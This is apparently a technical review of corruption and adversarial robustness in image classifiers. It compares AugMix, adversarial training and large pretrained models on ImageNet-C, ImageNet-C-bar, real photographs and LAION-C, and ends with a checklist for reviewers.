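$x'$ is a blended original with mixed label $y'$, $\bar{x}'$ is its AugMix counterpart and $\hat{x}'$ is its adversarial counterpart. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The corruption score covers 19 types, including the four validation corruptions. Interpolated adversarial training uses Mixup on both clean and adversarial images.

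| Training | Clean | Twenty-step PGD, radius 0.031 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.1 | 0.8 | 77.3 |
| AugMix | 96.5 | 0.2 | 91.7 |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.1 | 51.1 | 77.6 |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 95.3 | 53.5 | 87.7 |
| AugRmixAT, $\lambda_2 = 1$ | 98.2 | 53.2 | 92.4 |
| AugRmixAT, $\lambda_2 = 32$ | 89.1 | 57.5 | 81.8 |

Taken at face value, AugRmixAT with $\lambda_2 = 1$ removes the trade-off, since it beats standard training on clean images, AugMix on corruptions and plain adversarial training under attack. However, the CIFAR-10 tests used one-step, PGD and transfer attacks, and not AutoAttack. (A transfer attack reuses perturbations computed against another network.)

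There is good reason to doubt the figure of 53.2%. Accuracy was 88.0% under the one-step attack and about 35 points lower under the twenty-step attack. For plain adversarial training, the difference was only 8 points. Such a large gap can mean that the network's gradients are an unreliable guide for simple attacks, in which case a better attack would find more errors.

Earlier defences with similarly good results also did badly when retested. In Croce and Hein's main comparison at 8/255, seven CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy of 89.9% or more, and the adversarial accuracy of all seven was 15 to 40 points lower under AutoAttack than originally reported. AugRmixAT's gain on corruptions doesn't depend on whether its reported adversarial accuracy holds up, but that accuracy needs an independent test before anyone relies on it for security.

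The version with $\lambda_2 = 32$ looks more like an ordinary trade-off. Compared with $\lambda_2 = 1$, it gained 4.3 points of accuracy under attack but lost 9.0 on clean images and 10.7 on corrupted ones. Anyone combining the methods still has to decide how much each kind of accuracy matters.

### Choosing a point on the trade-off

The choice depends first on whether anyone can alter the images and would gain from doing so. A camera that sorts fruit in a closed factory doesn't need large-radius adversarial training, but people will try to get past a filter that blocks forbidden uploads. The norm and radius should match the changes an attacker can make. A small $\ell_\infty$ limit suits slight changes to an image file, but not a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

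A rough calculation then shows whether the protection is worth its cost. If a share $a$ of images come from an attacker, and a classifier has clean accuracy $C$ and adversarial accuracy $A$, its overall accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,C + a\,A$$

In Rusak and colleagues' results at a radius of 0.001, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images by 14.7 points and raises accuracy under attack by 40.4 points. It beats standard training on average only if the share of images that are attacked, $a$, is above $14.7/(14.7 + 40.4) = 27\%$. It beats Adversarial Noise Training only if $a$ is above 34%.

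On CIFAR-10, the best robust network loses much less clean accuracy. Compared with the AugMix network in the *AugRmixAT* tests, it is 2.8 points less accurate on clean images and about 73 points more accurate under attack, so its overall accuracy is higher once about 4% of images are adversarial. This comparison is approximate because the two networks differ in size and training data and were tested against different attacks.

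The calculation also gives all errors equal weight. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the term for attacked images should have ten times the weight, which lowers the break-even share. An attacker may also send more images after finding a weakness, so for an important system the present share of attacks is a poor guide to the future share.

For small images, downloading a network from RobustBench's collection is a better start than adversarial training from scratch, since few people can train on 300 million generated images. Those with enough computing power to run two networks can also combine a standard one with a robust one. MixedNUTS, an ensemble of this kind on RobustBench, has 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 69.7% under attack. A single robust network trained on the same number of generated images has 93.3% and 70.7%, so the ensemble gains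 about 2 points on clean images and loses 1 under attack.

Anyone who does train a network can add data first, since that can improve both clean and adversarial accuracy, and then adjust $\beta$ or the radius. If they set a minimum clean accuracy beforehand, the best setting is the one with the highest adversarial accuracy among those that meet the minimum. The final network should be tested with AutoAttack at the stated radius. If the defence includes randomness or a step that blocks gradients, the network should also be tested with an attack designed for that defence.

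## Checking that the gain is real

A defence can improve a network's ImageNet-C score without making it much better on corrupted images in general. The training images may happen to look like the test corruptions, the researchers may have tuned the method on ImageNet-C itself, or the average may improve even though the network got worse on one corruption. AugMix still helps on other corruptions, though less. On corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, it keeps about 60% of its improvement, while Patch Gaussian keeps only about an eighth. On real blurry photographs, AugMix lowers the error rate by 4 points, compared with 11 on synthetic blur.

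### Did the training images look like the test?

AugMix leaves out the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, which is all the benchmark's rule requires. But Rusak and colleagues noted that its posterised images still look rather like JPEG-compressed ones, and a method can benefit from such a resemblance without breaking the rule.

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each using a single basic image operation, and blended altered copies of each image as AugMix does. They tested the networks on motion blur, which none of them had trained on. Geometric operations such as shifting clearly improved accuracy, while colour changes did not, probably because several overlaid, shifted copies of a picture look much like a picture from a moving camera.

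To measure such resemblances, they defined the minimal sample distance (MSD) between an augmentation method and a corruption. The calculation has three steps.

1. Take a network with ordinary training and read off the numbers $\hat f(x)$ that its last hidden layer produces for an image $x$. Describe an alteration $t$ by how much it changes those numbers, averaged over a sample of images:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right]$$

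2. Average $f(c)$ over 100 random versions of the corruption $c$. This gives the corruption's centre.
3. Draw 100,000 alterations $a$ from the augmentation method and keep the distance from the centre to the nearest one:

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a}\; \left\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \right\|_2$$

Suppose the last layer had only two numbers and motion blur was centred at (3, 0). One method produces alterations at (3, 1), (−3, 1), (0, 5) and (0, −3), and another produces them only at (0, 1). Both methods have the same average, (0, 1), which is 3.2 from the blur's centre. But the first method's nearest alteration is 1 from the centre, so its MSD is 1, while the second method's is 3.2.

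The training alteration most similar to a corruption matters more than the average alteration because a network needs few examples to learn to handle that corruption. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

They then tested whether the distance predicts errors. They trained a network on each of the $2^9 = 512$ sets that nine basic operations can form. For each corruption, they ranked the sets by distance and by error, then compared the two rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. It was much lower for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). MSD therefore can't be used to tell whether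 posterising explains AugMix's gain on JPEG images.

A second experiment directly varied how closely the training alterations resembled the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 AugMix alterations, sorted them by their distance from the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on small fixed subsets, without the consistency loss. About 1,000 alterations picked at random worked as well as the usual 5 million. About 100 of the closest ones did better than ordinary AugMix, and a larger subset of the closest ones gave a gain of around one point. Training on the most distant ones lowered accuracy by around 5 points.

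AugMix's gain on motion blur is still real, since a network that learned to handle blur from overlaid shifts is useful on a shaky camera. But because overlaid shifts resemble motion blur, a good ImageNet-C score is weaker evidence of good results on corruptions that nobody has tested.

### ImageNet-C-bar

To test that inference, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$ (pronounced "ImageNet-C-bar"), from corruptions as unlike ImageNet-C's as possible.

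They started with 30 new corruptions based on common image filters, each at ten severities that left the picture recognisable. They built 100,000 candidate test sets from these, each with ten corruptions. A candidate qualified only if a standard network's average error on it was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C, because otherwise the search would have favoured the most destructive corruptions. For each new corruption they measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption and kept the ten that contributed most to the total. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

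The corruptions in C-bar include checkerboards that cover parts of the picture, sine waves, sparkles, several unusual kinds of noise, and the distortion of light refracted by water. The table gives error rates in per cent for ResNet-50, with corruptions applied in memory. The last column gives the improvement on C-bar as a share of the improvement on ImageNet-C.

| Training | ImageNet-C | C-bar | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on C-bar | Share kept |
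|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Adversarial Noise Training, 3x3 | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

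AugMix and Patch Gaussian are practically tied on ImageNet-C but 4.2 points apart on C-bar. Patch Gaussian adds only noise, so it has little to offer when the test contains few similar kinds of noise. Methods with a wide range of alterations keep more of their gain. (The last three rows come from published networks with different training settings and a single run each, so small differences between them and the other rows mean little.)

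All seven augmentation methods did worse on C-bar than on ImageNet-C. The difficulty of C-bar alone doesn't explain this, because five networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation had error rates between 3.4 points lower and 1.1 points higher on C-bar.

AugMix's 5.3-point improvement depends heavily on one corruption. Error on blue noise fell from 68.6% to 43.2%, which accounts for nearly half of the total improvement. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise and that their distance measure may have missed the similarity. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, the standard network's error is 57.4%, AugMix's is 54.3%, and AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have almost no advantage over the standard network.

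AugMix does better on the CIFAR-10 version of C-bar, which uses a partly different set of ten corruptions. It lowers the error from 27.1% to 16.0%, an improvement about 70% as large as its improvement on CIFAR-10-C. For Patch Gaussian, the improvement is about a third as large as on CIFAR-10-C.

### Did the researchers tune on the test?

Kireev and colleagues chose their perturbation radii on the test corruptions, and they say that the AugMix paper, the AdvProp paper and Rusak and colleagues selected their settings the same way. When Kireev and colleagues chose the radii on the validation corruptions instead, they got the same test accuracy. They consider this unsurprising because they were searching over a handful of values for a single number.

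Choosing a defence's settings on ImageNet-C's validation corruptions and reporting the result on its test corruptions is a weaker check than it looks. Mintun and colleagues argue that the validation corruptions are too similar to the test corruptions to serve as a proper held-out set. A harder test would be to choose the settings on ImageNet-C and report the result on ImageNet-C-bar, or the reverse.

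The size of a method's lead was also less stable than the choice of radius. On CIFAR-10, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT) beat plain $\ell_2$ adversarial training by 0.7 points on the test corruptions but only 0.2 on the validation corruptions. On ImageNet-100, the leads were 0.4 and 0.7 points respectively. RLAT led in all four comparisons, but the size of its lead is not very informative.

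Picking the best of several runs inflates a score even when the corruptions are unseen. Suppose a researcher tries eight equally good settings, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best score will then be about 0.3 points above the true value on average. That is trivial compared with AugMix's gain of 12 points or more on CIFAR-10-C, but it could account for the whole lead of a method that wins by 0.3 points. Running the chosen setting again and reporting the new score removes this bias.

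Tuning is a minor worry for AugMix itself, because its mCE hardly depends on the number and length of the chains.

### Effective robustness

Real photographs are a better test than any set of simulated corruptions. But as with mCE, a network can score better on them because it is more accurate in general, not because it is more robust.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two. They took 78 networks with standard training and plotted their accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set against their accuracy on a new set of photographs. The points lay close to a line, so a network's ordinary accuracy predicts how it will do on the new set. Effective robustness is the amount by which a network $f$ beats that prediction:

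$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy on the ordinary test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is the accuracy on the new set, and $\beta$ is the prediction from the line. The line is straight only after both accuracies are converted to logits, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%.

Taori and colleagues use a made-up pair of networks to show why this matters. Network A has 80% accuracy on the ordinary set and 75% on the new one, and network B has 90% and 76%. To complete the example, suppose the line for standard networks is $\mathrm{logit}(\beta) = \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1) - 0.7$. For A, the logit of 0.80 is 1.39, and subtracting 0.7 leaves 0.69, which converts back to an accuracy of 66.5%.

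| Network | Ordinary set | New set | Predicted on new set | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 66.5% | +8.5 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 81.7% | −5.7 points |

B is slightly more accurate than A on the new photographs, but only because it was a much better classifier to begin with, so whatever was done to A is worth copying.

A defence can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both the original and the new test set. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is a network's accuracy on the new set with the defence minus its accuracy there without it. On two tests that take the worst prediction among nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But for ResNet-50, relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the network was more accurate on both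 tests without the defence.

### Gains that carry over to real photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks and found that defences which worked on synthetic corruptions rarely helped on real photographs. One of their test sets was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had newly collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Among networks without standard training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness on adversarial attacks. Results on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, were similar.

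The finding is solid, and it refutes the idea that a good ImageNet-C score means robustness in general. But it doesn't show whether AugMix helps with real blur, which is what a camera user would want to know. ImageNetV2's photographs differ from the original ImageNet ones in subtle ways, such as the choice of objects and scenes, and aren't especially noisy or blurred. There was never much reason to expect AugMix to help with those differences.

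Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested this in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). They collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr by searching for the names of ImageNet categories plus the word "blurry". They also built ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories, and a set of shop fronts from Google StreetView. They trained the shop-front networks on pictures taken in North America in 2019 with a new camera system, then tested them on pictures that differed in one respect. The table gives error rates in per cent for ResNet-50.

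| Test images | Standard | AugMix | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic blur (ImageNet-C) | 65 | 54 | 55 |
| Real blurry photographs | 58.7 | 54.4 | 54.2 |
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | 63.9 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Shop fronts, older camera | 28.6 | 28.0 | 31.2 |
| Shop fronts, France | 56.7 | 55.4 | 59.1 |

The gains on real blur are genuine but less than half as large as those on synthetic blur. AugMix and DeepAugment together lowered the error by 20 points on synthetic blur and by 7.0 on real blur. AugMix alone lowered the error on real blur by 4.3 points. Better general accuracy might explain part of that gain, because AugMix also lowered the error on clean images by 1.4 points. It can't explain the combination's 7.0 points, because the combination did slightly worse than the standard network on clean images.

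With only 1,000 photographs, each error rate on real blur has a margin of about 3 points either way. Comparisons between networks on the same photographs can be more precise, but the 0.2-point difference between AugMix and DeepAugment is too small to be meaningful. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet-C is a good proxy for real corruptions in general, but these photographs cover only blur, which is not enough to establish that.

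Adversarial training at a radius of 4/255 raised the error on real blur to 71.6%, in line with its poor results on ImageNet-C at large radii.

ImageNet-R is indirect evidence because it contains renditions, such as embroidery, rather than corrupted photographs. Still, it shows that augmentation can help with unfamiliar textures not simulated in training. Taori and colleagues also found a gain on this test set, measuring an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix. But the gain doesn't always appear. Kireev and colleagues trained networks on 100 categories and found that AugMix images without the consistency loss lowered accuracy on renditions from 33.2% to 31.5%, while Stylized ImageNet raised it to 35.1%. They also used a smaller network and less training data, and any of these differences could be responsible.

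On the shop fronts, augmentation made little difference or increased the error. Images from the older camera raised the standard network's error by only 1.4 points over test images like those it was trained on, so a defence had little to recover. French shops roughly doubled the error for every method, because they look different from the shops in the training images and shifting or posterising an image can't reproduce that difference. DeepAugment's error was 2 to 3 points higher than standard training's on all the shop-front tests, including the one without a shift.

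A similar test on clothing varied the size, viewpoint and zoom of the pictures. AugMix raised the average score on the altered pictures from 55.1 to 57.3, and the score on ordinary pictures slightly more, from 77.6 to 80.4. The classifier therefore improved overall without becoming more robust.

*ImageNet-D* (2024) found another case where gains didn't transfer. On images of objects generated by a diffusion model, AugMix, DeepAugment, Adversarial Noise Training and Stylized ImageNet did no better than the standard network, or did worse, although all four had a better mCE. The test images aren't photographs, so the result matters less to someone classifying photographs.

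Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over only when the real change looks like something in the training images, which would reconcile the two camps. They didn't test this on real photographs, but it fits the results above, because AugMix's overlaid copies resemble blur and nothing in AugMix resembles a foreign building.

### Real cameras, lighting and weather

Blurry pictures from Flickr come from unknown cameras with unknown settings. *ImageNet-ES*, from *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), allows a more controlled test. It consists of ImageNet pictures displayed on a monitor and photographed under varied light and camera settings. A newer version, *ImageNet-ES Diverse*, from *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), uses printed pictures instead, because a glowing monitor responds to room light differently from an ordinary object.

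*Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes both test sets. The first has 64,000 photographs under two lighting conditions, and the second has 192,000 under six. In each light, the camera photographed every scene five times with automatic exposure and 27 times with manual settings, which works out at 1,000 scenes in each set. The manual settings combine three levels of sensor sensitivity (ISO 250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16).

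The brightest combination of these settings gives about 160,000 times the signal of the darkest. The slowest shutter lets in 250 times as much light as the fastest, the widest aperture lets in about 10 times as much as the narrowest, and the highest ISO amplifies the signal 64 times as much as the lowest. Noise and bad exposure also occur together in pictures taken with these settings, whereas ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time. A defence that handles noise and darkness separately may still fail on a dark, noisy picture.

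*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* reports that training on these camera and lighting variations, together with existing augmentation methods, also improved robustness on conventional benchmarks. It also found that choosing better camera settings can significantly improve accuracy. The 2025 study developed this into a system called Lens, which adjusts ISO, shutter speed and aperture to each scene. For anyone who controls the camera, this option is worth comparing with retraining the classifier, since well-exposed pictures reduce the need for a defence.

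Real weather is harder to reproduce in a studio, but classifiers can be tested on the DAWN photographs of traffic in bad weather. Saikia and colleagues compared only augmented networks on these photographs, so their result doesn't show how much augmentation improves on standard training.

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) offers a compromise between filters and real photographs by taking the depth of each part of the scene into account when it adds fog or blur. Many simulated corruptions don't account for distance. In real fog, a distant car fades more than a near one. If 50 metres of fog removes half the light coming from an object, 100 metres removes three quarters. Similarly, a camera focused on the foreground blurs the background.

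ImageNet has no depth measurements, so "3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation" estimates depth with a separate network, MiDaS, and uses it to simulate fog and two kinds of focus blur. Errors in the estimated depth will make some of the fog look odd, but the simulated images are still a sensible extra test for classifiers used with outdoor cameras. The same programs can also produce training images, but a network trained on them needs a different test.

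### What the average hides

**Single corruptions.** Kireev and colleagues write that $\ell_2$ adversarial training improved accuracy on every type of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, but their table of individual corruptions shows that accuracy fell from 88.5% to 77.5% on fog and from 76.4% to 63.5% on contrast. When the corruptions are sorted into ImageNet-C's four groups, average accuracy on weather also fell slightly, from 86.3% to 85.8%, because the loss on fog outweighed the gains on snow and frost.

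AugMix has no comparable weak spot on ImageNet-C, but its gain varies by corruption. In the results of Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, its corruption error was 16 points lower than the standard network's on zoom blur and 14 points lower on contrast, but only 1 point lower on fog. The AugMix paper reported a much larger gain on fog. The average is therefore an unreliable guide for a user who cares about fog.

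Testing on unfamiliar corruptions can reveal larger losses. On C-bar, AugMix raised the error on brown noise only slightly, from 37.5% to 38.8%, but Adversarial Noise Training raised the error on checkerboards from 49.4% to 56.9%. On the CIFAR-10 version, Patch Gaussian raised the error on colour fringes, a lens fault in which the colours don't line up, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

An average over five corruption severities may favour a method that helps mainly on images too corrupted for anyone to use. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Kireev and colleagues reported on ImageNet-100-C. Fast PAT, the perceptual form of adversarial training, used a larger network than the other methods.

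| Training | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6 | 70.9 | 58.7 | 47.3 | 35.2 | 25.4 |
| AugMix without consistency loss | 86.7 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 53.9 | 41.1 | 29.5 |
| Adversarial Noise Training, 3x3 | 85.9 | 74.2 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 49.8 | 39.3 |
| Fast PAT | 71.5 | 61.7 | 52.7 | 45.7 | 36.6 | 29.1 |

Adversarial Noise Training beats this version of AugMix by 9.8 points at severity 5 but by only 0.3 at severity 1. For a camera that mostly produces mild corruptions, the two are about equally good. Fast PAT beats standard training at the two highest severities but is 9 points worse at the lowest and 15 points worse on clean images.

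A defence can improve accuracy on most categories but reduce it on a few, such as species that differ mainly in colour. Detecting this takes care because ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per category. Suppose two networks are equally accurate, but on 10% of images only one of them is right. The difference between their accuracies in any one category then has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so around 20 of the 1,000 categories would seem to lose 9 points or more by chance. A loss is believable if it reappears with a second training seed, or if it affects a group of related categories chosen in advance.

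### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can work through these questions in order and stop trusting the claim at the first bad answer.

1. Does the paper list every alteration used in training? Put a few dozen of the training images next to the test corruptions. If some look alike, treat those corruptions as partly seen, whatever the operations are called.
2. How much of the gain survives on C-bar? Divide the improvement there by the improvement on ImageNet-C. AugMix's 60% is a reasonable standard. At 13%, as with Patch Gaussian, the claim should cover only the kind of corruption in training.
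3. Which images did the researchers use to choose their settings, and how many settings did they try? If they used the test corruptions and lead by less than a point, ask for fresh runs of the chosen setting and a result on corruptions they didn't tune on.
4. Is the network more robust, or just more accurate? Ask for effective and relative robustness, and accept the claim only if both are positive.
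5. Do the real photographs contain the problem that the defence is meant to solve? A failure on French shop fronts doesn't count against a method for blur, and a success on paintings doesn't prove that it works in fog.
6. Are there enough photographs? If two networks disagree on 20% of them, it takes about 900 to distinguish a 3-point difference from chance.
7. What is the worst result for any single corruption, severity or group of categories? If a corruption that matters to the user got worse, a better average doesn't make up for it.

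## What augmentation adds to large pretrained models

Most of the evidence on augmentation and adversarial training comes from ResNets trained only on ImageNet. Many people now start from a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images. The best of these models make less than half as many errors on ImageNet-C as the best augmented ResNet-50, so augmentation can improve their results on that test only a little. Small pretrained models lose far more accuracy under corruption, so augmentation could still help them considerably.

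### Scores on ImageNet-C

CLIP-type models learn to match pictures with their captions. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are self-supervised: they learn from pictures without captions or labels. To turn such a model into an ImageNet classifier, researchers often freeze its parameters and train only a linear classifier on its outputs, using clean photographs. *DINOv2* (2023) and *DINOv3* (2025) both test models this way. The table compares their results with those of networks trained on ImageNet alone. The figures for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, come from *Suppress and Diversify*.

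| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 53.6 |
| ConvNeXt-base, ImageNet only | 84.0 | 53.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G, 224 pixels | 86.2 | 45.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g, 224 pixels | 86.5 | 28.2 |
| EVA-CLIP, 448 pixels | 87.9 | 33.0 |
| SigLIP 2, 512 pixels | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g, 448 pixels | 87.3 | 24.1 |
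| PEcore, 448 pixels | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv3, 512 pixels | 88.4 | 19.6 |

The first three scores are mCEs. The scores for the pretrained models are probably mCEs too, but their tables don't give the unit, so they could be plain error rates. The main comparison holds either way, because dividing by AlexNet's error to get mCE makes every figure larger. DINOv3 therefore misclassifies at most 19.6% of corrupted images, compared with 40.1% for the best augmented ResNet-50, which was trained with DeepAugment and PRIME.

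Part of the advantage may come from larger input images. DINOv2's largest model improved from 28.2 to 24.1 when the input grew from 224 to 448 pixels, although the two scores come from different papers.

These figures also limit what augmentation could add. DINOv3 misclassifies 11.6% of clean images. If its score is an mCE, it misclassifies about 15% of corrupted images, so corruption lowers its accuracy by about 4 points. If the score is a plain error rate, the drop is about 8 points. A defence could not recover more than that without also improving clean accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 loses 37 points. DINOv2's smallest model, ViT-S, scores 54.4 and loses at least 23 points, so a defence could improve it far more than the largest models.

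### Size, data and augmentation

Model size has a large effect on mCE. DINOv2's four models score 54.4, 42.7, 31.5 and 28.2, from smallest to largest, but the smaller ones learned by imitating the largest, so these scores don't isolate the effect of size. The effect is smaller in networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. *Suppress and Diversify* reports mCEs of 60.9, 56.2 and 53.6 for the tiny, small and base versions of ConvNeXt, all trained with the same recipe.

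Size alone is not enough, however. EVA-CLIP has 18 billion parameters and DINOv3 about 7 billion, yet EVA-CLIP scores much worse. Web-DINO, another self-supervised model with 7 billion parameters, scores 31.2, which is also worse than DINOv3's 19.6.

The effect of training data is harder to isolate, because models trained on different images usually differ in their training methods too. OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion captioned web images, scores 45.3. iBOT, a smaller model trained on ImageNet-22k (a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images), scores 43.9. DINOv2's largest model, trained on 142 million images, has nearly the same clean accuracy as OpenCLIP but scores 28.2. Training on more web images therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to corruption.

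A small model can also acquire much of this robustness without training on web images itself. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) presents Proteus, a method that uses only ImageNet's 1.2 million training images to teach student networks to imitate DINOv2 models.

| Network | DINOv2, clean accuracy (%) | Student, clean accuracy (%) | DINOv2, ImageNet-C score | Student, ImageNet-C score |
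|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 81.2 | 81.8 | 54.3 | 50.5 |
| ViT-B | 83.4 | 84.9 | 42.8 | 38.6 |
| ViT-L | 86.3 | 86.2 | 31.4 | 29.9 |

The students beat same-sized DINOv2 models on ImageNet-C at all three sizes. Web images still matter because the teachers had learned from them, but the students could learn the resulting robustness from ordinary photographs. They did slightly worse than DINOv2 on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult natural photographs, and the study suggests this may be due to a lack of training data.

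Augmentation accounts for much of the improvement in networks trained from scratch. PyTorch's newer training recipe, built around TrivialAugment, lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 66.5 and raised its clean accuracy from 75.7% to 80.7%. The recipe also trains for 600 epochs instead of 90, so not all of the gain is due to augmentation. A ConvNeXt-tiny of about the same size reaches an mCE of 60.9 with this recipe, so the newer architecture lowers mCE by roughly another 6 points.

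None of these comparisons changes only the augmentation of a web-pretrained model. DINO training also uses augmentation, optimising the models to produce similar outputs for differently cropped, recoloured and blurred views of the same picture. Augmentation may therefore contribute to their robustness, along with model size and training data.

### LAION-C: is ImageNet-C still a test of unseen corruptions?

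Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests unseen corruptions when a model has trained on web images. They searched LAION, a large collection of such images, for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and compressed pictures.

They therefore built a test from six artificial distortions, each at five strengths:

- **Mosaic** replaces small tiles of the picture with other pictures of similar average colour.
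- **Glitched** shifts random regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart. The strongest level shifts 20 regions by twice the width of the image.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- **Stickers** pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 by 14 grid.

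The test images come from ImageNet's validation set, sorted into 16 broad categories such as "dog" and "boat". Each category has 273 images, which makes about 131,000 in total after distortion. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose models from 2024, and 19 people. The people saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had 2 seconds to choose a category. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would give 6.25%.

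| Model or observer | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
| EVA02-L | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 |
| ViT-H, CLIP-type | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 88.2 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, CLIP-type | 54.8 | 53.0 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 52.2 | 20.8 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |
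| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 |
| Best human | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 |
| Average human | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 |

The ResNet-50 is 81.2% accurate on clean ImageNet photographs but gets only a fifth of these distorted images right. Large pretrained models do far better on them, so their robustness can't come only from having trained on ImageNet-C's kinds of corruption. The published results table includes no network trained with AugMix, PRIME or DeepAugment, so it doesn't show how much those methods would help.

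The best models beat the best people overall because of their scores on the shapes, stickers and checkerboards. On the other three distortions, the best people averaged 64.0% and EVA-G averaged 57.7%. The "best human" row also combines different people, since each participant saw only two of the six distortions, with five blocks of pictures for each.

Models and people also made mistakes on different images. Li and colleagues measured how much their errors overlapped, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and no model scored much above 0.4. The researchers suspect that models use the background. At the strongest level, stickers hide about 92% of the object and shapes about 93%, so a model may recognise a boat mainly from the water around it. Using this context is legitimate, but it would not help a model recognise a boat on a trailer.

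The evidence that these distortions are new to web-trained models is indirect. Part of it is that models are less accurate on them, but a distortion can also lower accuracy by removing information. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H on 336,000 images distorted in the same ways. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, which shows that most of the images were still recognisable, though accuracy on stickers reached only 67.4%.

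Li and colleagues also compared the datasets by FID and found a distance from LAION of about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports their claim, but FID doesn't measure how many mosaics or glitched pictures LAION contains. Both are familiar styles of digital art, and the glitch distortion is based on a public program for making glitched pictures. It is therefore safer to describe these distortions as rare in training than as unseen.

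Training on a collection that includes corrupted pictures isn't enough to make a model robust to them, so exposure alone doesn't explain good ImageNet-C scores. OpenCLIP was trained on LAION, which includes such pictures, but it scores 45.3 on ImageNet-C, much worse than DINOv2.

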